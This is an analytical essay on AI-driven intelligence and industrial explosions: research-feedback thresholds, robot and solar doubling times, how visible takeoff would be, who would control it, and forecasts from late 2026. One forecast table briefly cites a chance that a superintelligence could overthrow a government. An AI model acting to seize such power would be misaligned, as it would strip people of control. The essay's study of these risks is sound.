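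The Manhattan Project took up only a small part of the United States, although Niels Bohr reportedly said that building the bomb had meant "turning the whole country into a factory". By Brookings' figures, the project cost about 0.6% of US spending on the war and less than a third of US spending on tanks. Wellerstein estimates that it involved about one American in a thousand, and cites records showing that it used about 0.9% of the nation's electricity. The project diverted resources from an economy already large enough to provide them.

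The same would be true today. At current prices the project would cost roughly $40 billion over four years, which is less than 1% of what the United States invests in a single year. A hundred such projects at once would cost about $1 trillion a year, or a fifth of that investment. A few directed programmes would therefore not have to wait for the economy to grow, but an equally capital-intensive effort across all of science might. Particular machines could run short much sooner than money. For example, a chip programme that needed ASML's equipment would have to outbid the chip makers or wait.

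### When research produces more researchers

Even if the economy can afford a research programme, its results may not speed up the next one. The Manhattan Project did not make physicists more numerous. Davidson and colleagues work out when AI-driven research would keep accelerating in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Their condition for explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, can be written as

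a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + a₃r₃/w + a₄ > 1

For each kind of work, a is the share that AI does, and r is the returns to research effort in that field. Labour's share of income is w.

| Kind of work | Share done by AI | Value of r | Contribution if AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | a₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Chip research | a₂ | 5 | 5 |
| General research (everything else) | a₃ | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary production | a₄ | None | 1 |

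The model's diminishing-returns parameter, β, is the inverse of r. For general research β is about 3.1, so research effort has to double about three times for the technology to double once. (This matches the β in the earlier formula for software growth only when λ is 1.)

The condition compares an increase in AI labour with the further increase it causes. Suppose AI does a fifth of chip research and the supply of AI labour rises by 1%. Total effort in chip research then rises by 0.2%, and with r at 5, chips become 1% better. Those chips can run 1% more AI labour, which equals the original increase. If AI did more than a fifth of the research, each increase would lead to a larger one.

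General research increases the supply of AI labour less directly. If AI does all of this research, 1% more AI labour improves general technology by about 0.32%. Once firms have invested in more equipment to match, output rises by 0.32/0.6, or about 0.54%. If people spend a constant share of their income on chips, the supply of AI labour also rises by about 0.54%, roughly half the original increase.

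The paper's main thresholds follow from these values.

| What AI does | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 13% of all research and production | 0.13 × (1 + 5 + 0.54 + 1) | About 1 |
| 17% of software and chip research | 0.17 × (1 + 5) | About 1 |
| 20% of chip research | 0.20 × 5 | 1 |
| All software research | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| All general research | 0.32/0.6 | 0.54 |
| All general research and 10% of chip research | 0.54 + 0.10 × 5 | 1.04 |

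The model puts software alone exactly on the borderline, so it does not settle the dispute over whether the software loop can sustain itself. A little automation elsewhere would push it past that point. In the paper's simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of everything else, which gives a total of about 1.33. Simulated growth becomes infinite within six years, though real growth would reach physical limits first.

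For physical research, the last two rows matter most. The figure of 0.54 depends on a labour share of 0.6. It would be 0.48 with a share of two-thirds and 0.65 with a share of one half. Labour's share would have to fall to about a third before general research could reach the threshold alone, and a fall that large would probably mean machines had already taken over much of ordinary production.

General research speeds up further research only by expanding the wider economy. For example, if AI researchers find a cheaper way to make steel, output rises, and people spend some of the extra income on chips that run more AI researchers. General research therefore cannot keep accelerating itself before the economy expands, because that expansion pays for the additional researchers. Chip research does not have this limitation, because existing factories can make the better chips.

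Biology counts as general research here, so a biology programme would need either a richer economy or better AI from elsewhere to keep accelerating through this kind of feedback.

### Whether chip research deserves so much weight

Chip research matters so much because computer chips have improved very quickly compared with the growth in research on them. A 2020 study of research productivity by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that research effort on chips had grown 18-fold since the early 1970s, or a little over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times in the same period. Dividing 21 by a little over four gives an r of about 5.

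The calculation attributes all the improvement to research effort, but chip makers were also building larger and more expensive factories. They learned a great deal from running them, for example by tracing faults in millions of finished chips and adjusting the process. Research effort is also measured by spending, which includes laboratory equipment as well as thinking, and AI researchers would add only the thinking.

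These causes are hard to separate in the historical record because research, factories and production all grew together, but invented numbers can illustrate the possible error. Suppose physical equipment mattered as much as thinking. If both grew equally fast, only half of the return comes from thinking, and r for thinking alone falls to 2.5. If equipment doubled twice as many times as thinking, the two together amount to about 6.3 doublings of effort. Their combined r is then about 3.3, and the half due to thinking is about 1.7.

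| Role of physical equipment | r for thinking alone | Chip research AI must do, alone | Chip research AI must do if it also does all general research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20% | 9% |
| As important as thinking, and grew as fast | 2.5 | 40% | 18% |
| As important as thinking, and grew through twice as many doublings | 1.7 | 60% | 28% |

The thresholds rise a lot but stay well below full automation. The rest of the return to chip research would still arrive, but only as fast as companies could build the equipment.

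Present-day chip design is another reason to doubt the 20% threshold. Engineers already leave much of the layout and checking of circuits to software. If that amounts to a fifth of chip research, the model implies that progress should already be accelerating by itself, but there is little sign of this. The comparison is rough, because it is unclear how to count tasks that no human team could do by hand. Still, it suggests either that the estimate of r is too high or that the remaining human and physical tasks slow progress more than the simple condition allows.

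### Bottlenecks and a much slower forecast

The condition assumes that tasks are fairly easy to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 1. When the elasticity is lower, the tasks AI has taken over matter less and less as AI gets better at them, and the remaining tasks become bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues find that these bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI keeps taking over tasks fast enough.

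That qualification is demanding. Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in chip research, all tasks start out equally important, and the elasticity is 0.5. AI then gets ten times as much done on each of its tasks, while people get the same amount done on each of theirs. The weight of AI's tasks, meaning their share of the effect of any further improvement, falls from 20% to about 2.4%. To keep it at 20%, AI would have to be doing about 71% of the tasks. To stay at the threshold, AI would therefore have to keep taking over the work that people found hardest to hand over.

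Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put these "weak links" at the centre of their forecast. They model an economy in which every task is essential and the elasticity between tasks is 0.3. If AI became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of GDP and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would add about 2% to output if σ were 0.5 and less than 1% if it were 0.3. Infinite productivity in half of all the work that people do, worth a third of GDP, would add just under 20% with σ at 0.3.

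These results measure what AI adds by doing its present share of the work, not what it might discover, so we can learn little from them about research. Jones and Tonetti therefore also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up the search for new ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation.

In a simulation where AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are better treated as the number of years after such a change begins.

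Jones and Tonetti marked the March version of their paper as preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critique written after Jones gave a talk on the subject, quotes 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly from automation arriving earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

Their measurements are also uncertain. They asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period, and they call this a "heroic measurement". On these estimates, machines in private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

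The disagreement with Davidson and colleagues is mostly about pace. Jones and Tonetti also have a measure of feedback, Φ, with a threshold at 1. It is 0.95 for business in general and 2.06 for the computer industry. Even at 2.06, growth takes about 40 years to run away, because people still do some essential tasks until late in the process. A rough formula that ignores this delay gives the time as 1/((Φ − 1) × g), where g is the initial growth rate. With g at 4.2%, the result is 23 years for a Φ of 2.06 and about 600 years for a Φ of 1.04.

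The last figure shows that narrowly passing the threshold may make no practical difference for a very long time. It is not a forecast for the combination of all general research and a tenth of chip research, although that also scored 1.04. The two papers measure feedback differently, and AI and chips improve much faster than 4.2% a year.

The tasks that hold back growth in the wider economy need not hold back a research programme. In Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of these "weak links". A chip laboratory does not need more nurses, teachers or electricians than the country already has, so it could become much faster while GDP grew slowly. Its own weak links, such as test wafers and scarce machines, would limit its speed.

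### How AI-directed workers and robots could expand production

If research did run short of equipment, its pace would depend on how quickly AI could build more. In the first stage of the "industrial explosion" that Forethought expects, AI would watch workers through cameras and other sensors, advise each of them and reorganise the factories around them. This stage would need no new robots.

Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.

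| Source of the gain | Evidence | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| Every worker performs like the best | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | About 2 times |
| Every firm performs like the best | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average | About 3 times |
| More people do manual work | AI has taken over office jobs | About 2 times |

Multiplying these three gains gives 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. The multiplication is the weakest step, because they overlap. Top firms do better partly because they employ better workers, so the calculation counts some of that advantage twice. They may also have newer machines, which advice from AI would not provide.

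The third gain is limited in the same way as the pump factory. If labour has an output elasticity of about 0.7, as that example implied, doubling the number of workers using the same machines multiplies output by only 1.6. If we use 1.5 for workers and 2 for firms to allow for the overlap, the total is about a fivefold gain. This would still be an extraordinary increase, and it assumes that millions of people would agree to change jobs and let AI direct them.

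Even a modest version of this stage would help a research programme. Better-organised builders could finish a laboratory sooner, and existing factories could make more instruments. An increase in national output much smaller than tenfold would be enough if the programme could claim most of it.

In the second stage, robots do the physical work, including making more robots and factories. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long the robots would take to double in number, assuming present-day physical technology and abundant AI to control them.

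The first method estimates how fast factories could reproduce themselves. According to the data, American manufacturing produces about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment it uses. If all that value consisted of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought judges that AI management could shorten this by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

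The second method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive an hour as the average worker could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, and would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories at that speed would be extremely expensive, which lengthens the estimate to one or two years. Cheaper AI labour in robot production then shortens it to about one year.

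Forethought rightly puts less weight on this method. The $240,000 figure assumes that a robot earns what scarce human labour earns today. If robots became plentiful, the value of an hour's manual work would probably fall, unless the supply of machines and materials kept up. The method also assumes that a robot's earnings could immediately buy another robot, but the mines, motor factories and chip plants that supply the parts would have to expand first.

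Both estimates assume that all output goes into further growth. At present people consume about 80% of it, and if that continued, the doubling time would be about five years instead of one. The share of output reinvested affects the result more than most of the engineering details. Competition between countries might raise that share, and a company that owned its robots could choose to reinvest everything.

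The number of robots would grow faster as robots became easier to make. Forethought expects, based on other industries, that the number of robots will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. There would be 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

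### A check against the whole supply chain

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) tests the one-year figure with US data on how much each of 398 sectors buys from the others, including steel, electricity and machinery, and how much equipment it uses. Binder uses these data to calculate the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could reproduce itself with today's production methods. The table assumes that factories run around the clock, as in wartime, with pauses for maintenance.

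| Costs and delays included | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Poorer ores and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Time to build factories and install equipment | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

This is better evidence than the price of a single robot because it includes costs back to the mining of raw materials. It also depends little on how cheap AI and robots become. If both cost ten times as much as Binder's central estimate, the doubling time in the second row rises from 11 months to a year and a half. But it is not fully independent of Forethought's estimate, since Binder was one of two people who suggested Forethought's first method.

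The most doubtful assumption is full automation. If robots could do everything except a few essential jobs, those jobs would slow growth as Jones and Tonetti describe. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) repeats the one-year estimate, but only for an economy in which AI can do all human cognitive work and robots have taken over the rest. Binder argues that forecasts of slow growth are really predictions that full automation will not happen.

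The United States also has the wrong mix of industries for such growth. To grow at the maximum rate, it would need to raise machinery from about 1% of the economy to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. The second part of Binder's series finds that this shift would take several years.

It also finds that a fast-growing automated sector that began at 0.1% of GDP would double the size of the whole economy in about 12 years. The sector would be small for most of that time. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, it would reach about 3% of GDP after six years, roughly the share the United States now spends on research and development. If its owners used it to build laboratories and instruments, physical research would have its own industrial base and could expand greatly before most people noticed any change in the economy.

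A sector that small would struggle to make everything it needed, though. It would have to buy advanced chips, bearings and chemicals from ordinary suppliers, and could then grow only as fast as they did. It would also need robots able to do almost any industrial job, so even without automating the whole economy, it would need the technology to do so.

### Energy for rapid growth

An economy that doubled every year would soon need far more electricity. Binder estimates that building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's oil, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. With solar panels and batteries at the prices expected for 2030, the maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, so doubling takes about 18 months instead of 11.

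The fourth part of the series is about how much better a solar power system could be if engineers designed it to reproduce quickly. The key measure is energy payback time, the time a system takes to generate the energy needed to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days, and a supply of such panels can't reproduce itself faster than that.

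Binder estimates that solar power in an electrified version of today's economy would have a payback time of about 1.6 years, counting the whole supply chain. Much of the material in today's panels protects them outdoors for 25 years, but in an economy that doubled every few months, panels that lasted only one year would be good enough. Binder therefore designs a system with very thin panels, overnight storage and 1,000-kilometre power lines, and estimates its payback time at about ten days.

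The factories also take energy to build. In a stable economy that energy is spread over decades of output, but in one that doubles within weeks most factories are new and have made very little. Including this energy lengthens the shortest possible doubling time to about 13 days, and the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises it to 16. With up to 12 days of delay at every link in the supply chain, the estimates for Binder's different designs range from about ten days to a month.

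Epoch AI could think of only this one public example of the single-technology studies it recommends. The estimate has the advantage of using known physics and many separate components, so an error in one component would not change it much. But it depends on perovskite tandem cells, a type of solar cell that no one has yet produced at large scale, and on abundant robots to make and install everything. It also describes what such a system could do after decades' worth of engineering, without estimating how long AI would take to develop it.

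Even then, the economy would not double every two weeks. In Binder's calculation for today's technology, making all energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel then become the main limits. The third part of the series looks for faster ways to make such goods, including cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and older methods that use more labour. Binder expects robots, vehicles and silicon chips to be harder to speed up than solar power, because they have longer supply chains and are more complicated to make. A research programme's laboratories would need many of the same products.

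## How fast and how visible takeoff would be on each route

A programme that had to build its own factories and laboratories would start slowly, and its suppliers and neighbours could watch it grow. Software research could speed up within months in existing data centres. The routes also differ in who would control the results.

| Route | When research speeds up | What outsiders would see | Who would control it |
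|---|---|---|---|
| Software first | Within months of AI taking over AI research, if returns are high enough | Little, unless developers publish figures or release their best models | Owners of AI chips and algorithms |
| Chip technology | After many months, once factories produce better chips | New chips on sale, orders for equipment | The same owners, plus the chip supply chain |
| Centralised laboratory programme | As soon as AI can plan experiments well, but modestly at first | Laboratories, equipment orders, trials | Whoever pays for the laboratories and holds the data |
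| Broad automation, including chip production | Over years, as robots and factories accumulate | Job losses, construction, new power stations | Many firms, and countries with large industries |

### Gradual, bumpy and rapid

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. They measure progress in effective compute, where each order of magnitude is roughly a year of progress at the recent pace.

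In the gradual scenario, the software and chip technology feedback loops are too weak to make progress accelerate. AI keeps improving at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 until robots are building chip factories and the machines inside them. Even then, growth starts slowly because a factory takes years to build, but it eventually becomes extremely fast because physical limits are far away.

In the bumpy scenario, a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude, roughly the size of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Further progress then depends on better chips and new factories, which contribute slowly at first and very quickly later.

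In the rapid scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI can shorten the delays in making chips and building factories, so the chip feedback loops become the main source of progress before anyone notices software progress slowing.

The rapid scenario therefore depends on two conditions. The first is about six years of progress in one year, and Davidson and Houlden's forecast implies a chance of between 20% and 60% that this happens. The second, that skill at software research carries over quickly to physical industry, has much less evidence behind it. An AI that is superb at designing algorithms might still take years to learn how to build a chip factory faster, which would cause a lull even after a very large software explosion.

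Centralised physical research would matter most during such a lull. AI developers would have far better systems than today's, but they would have little left to gain from algorithms and would be waiting for chips. Laboratories directed by those systems could start work immediately. Davidson and colleagues say there has been relatively little strategic thinking about the gradual and bumpy scenarios.

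None of the three routes is as sudden as the "fast takeoff" over minutes, hours or days that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014. Davidson and colleagues now think such a takeoff is very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a model takes months. But they find it conceivable that effective compute could one day double daily, about 100 times as fast as now, partly because fruit flies, and so their brains, can double in number in about a day. They acknowledge that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, so growing general-purpose chips might take longer.

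### How much room there is to grow

How long an explosion could last depends on how far each feedback loop is from its physical limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates this distance for each loop.

| Source of growth | Room, in orders of magnitude | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 (range 9 to 15) | Training an expert-level AI takes 10²⁹ operations and a human lifetime of learning about 10²⁴, a gap of 5. Improving on the brain adds 4 to 10. |
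| Chip technology | About 6 | Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips now manage about 10¹³. |
| Chip production on Earth | About 5 | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold, and solar power raises total energy use 3,000-fold. |

The total is about 23 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would add another nine.

Forethought calls this a rough research note and has less confidence than usual in its methods. The software estimate is the least reliable. It assumes that an operation on a chip is worth as much as one in the brain, and its figure of 10²⁹ operations comes from a guess, made in early 2025, about how much computation GPT-6 would need. That guess looks too high, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶. If developers reach expert level with 10²⁷, the gap between AI and human learning is three orders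 of magnitude instead of five. The middle estimate for software then falls from 12 orders of magnitude to 10, because developers would have used up some of the room for improvement before takeoff began.

A correction of that size would make little difference to the bumpy scenario, where software progress slows long before it reaches physical limits. It matters more for extreme outcomes such as ten years of progress in one year, which would use up ten orders of magnitude.

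### What outsiders would notice

Companies use their newest AI systems internally first. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could therefore take over a large part of AI research without outsiders knowing. Laws that require AI companies to report to governments either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what to measure. Some companies publish figures voluntarily. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites OpenAI's disclosure that the heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer of 2026. Outsiders can easily see a data centre, but they can't tell by looking at it whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to redesign the next model.

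Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how companies divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. These reports would have to be frequent, because if progress became ten times as fast, the three months between quarterly reports would contain two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

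Erdil and Barnett predict nearly the opposite. In their essay for Epoch AI, they expect takeoff to be "diffuse and salient", meaning that it would spread across the economy and most people would notice it. In their scenario, developers build more computing infrastructure, AI learns more tasks, and companies use it in one industry after another. Several waves of automation displace workers on a large scale and change public opinion before AI brings explosive progress in medicine, technology or the economy. They therefore advise people to plan for AI taking over jobs step by step over several years or even decades.

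If they are right, governments will have plenty of warning. They may also face voters who have lost their jobs and want AI slowed down, which could delay the later acceleration in research.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) puts these events in the reverse order. Patel argues that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. For example, it can solve famous mathematical problems but can't replace a video editor. AI research is an exception because so much of it has measurable goals. On this view, AI could match the best AI researchers while most office workers still had their jobs, and would become able to replace those workers generally within about a year. The public would get its clearest warning after research had taken off. Events up to late 2026 look more like Patel's order, but they don't test either side's main prediction, because no part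 of science has yet accelerated explosively.

A centralised physical programme would be easier to spot than a software explosion, but it would not cause the disruption that Erdil and Barnett expect. A biology programme has to order DNA and chemicals, hire technicians and recruit patients for trials, and companies list most trials in public registers. A chip programme has to book time at one of a few advanced factories. Suppliers would probably notice first. Most other people's jobs need not change. Even if the programme involved the same share of Americans as the Manhattan Project did, it would need only about 340,000 people, many of them in new jobs.

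These traces reveal a programme's size but not its progress. From outside, a laboratory where AI chooses the experiments looks like any other, and a programme that begins in existing laboratories leaves fewer traces. Governments can also hide a programme's purpose. The Manhattan Project built whole towns, yet most Americans learned what they were for only after the bombing of Hiroshima.

Outsiders might see physical and biological experiments years before the results, whereas with software they may see nothing before the finished model. For example, if an AI-designed drug entered trials in January 2028 and moved as fast as osimertinib, a lung cancer drug that took 984 days to get from entering trials to approval, it would be approved in September 2030.

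### Who would be in control

On the software route, whoever has the most AI chips and the best algorithms can improve fastest. Davidson and colleagues think the fastest improvement would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power and most of the leading developers. If the intelligence explosion were large enough, one country or even one company could pull far ahead. Chan and colleagues point out that companies, states and branches of government can check each other only while nobody can vastly out-think everyone else. A government could, for example, turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one.

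Whoever has that control could also lose it suddenly, because a thief can copy software but not a chip factory. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviews the head of the Alignment Research Center, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking in a personal capacity. Christiano argues that AI companies should pause work on algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion.

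If progress depends on better chips, the owners of AI still control it directly, but they need chip companies in several other countries. Any of these could slow progress by withholding machines or materials, so power would be more widely spread.

If progress depends on building many more chip factories, mines and power stations, Davidson and colleagues expect China and the Gulf states to play a larger part, because they can expand industry quickly and have more permissive rules. Authoritarian governments may also be able to hold down consumption and invest more. That could be a large advantage, because the number of robots grows much faster when an economy reinvests more of its output.

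A state-led laboratory programme fits none of these cases well. The American government's Genesis Mission has national laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data, but it relies partly on companies for AI and does not run the chip supply chain or heavy industry. Dille (2026), in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*, reports that the Department of Energy is already using AI agents across its laboratories and working towards a broader network. Gil, the mission's director, told Zhang he envisions an "Internet of Science".

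The state and AI developers would share control of such a programme. The state would decide which experiments to fund and could hold the combined data, while developers would decide which models to offer and on what terms. A government could depend less on developers by training its own models or compelling companies to cooperate, though it would still need equipment suppliers and, for medical research, volunteers. It would therefore be harder for one company to seize control than on the software route, but a weapons research programme could still greatly strengthen the government that ran it.

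Genesis has been highly visible so far. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reports that applications came from all 50 states. Genesis is this open because it awards public grants, and not every government programme would be. But Genesis also covers national security, and some of the national laboratories do secret work on nuclear weapons.

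### Forecasts from November 2026

Several forecasts appeared within two weeks of one another but concern different events. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil on Patel's podcast, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil, 27 November | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
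| Kokotajlo, 27 November | The same | Over 50% |
| Erdil, 27 November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Patel, 13 November | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Patel, 13 November | AI at least matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Christiano, 16 November | Superintelligence could overthrow the government, if nobody slows development | One in three within a year |

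Erdil's lower number comes mainly from doubt about the software loop. Erdil still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The 2040 date is harder to interpret because Patel does not define "full automation" when introducing the debate. If it includes physical work, superhuman AI researchers could arrive a decade or more before an economy without human workers.

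Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. That estimate changed largely because AI had just solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI is even better suited to AI research than to mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, but an AI developer benefits from any change that makes training more efficient, even if nobody understands why it works.

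In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This is a good reason to doubt that AI can yet run a research department. It is weaker evidence against Patel's argument, because a developer could make a lot of progress through measurable improvements while people still chose the direction of research.

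Their larger disagreement is about what happens after AI becomes capable. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast it transforms society will depend on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, they accept that clinical trials may be the bottleneck and ask how to speed them up, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations or redesigning regulatory institutions. A state-led programme might have an advantage, because the government that pays for the experiments can also change the rules for trials.
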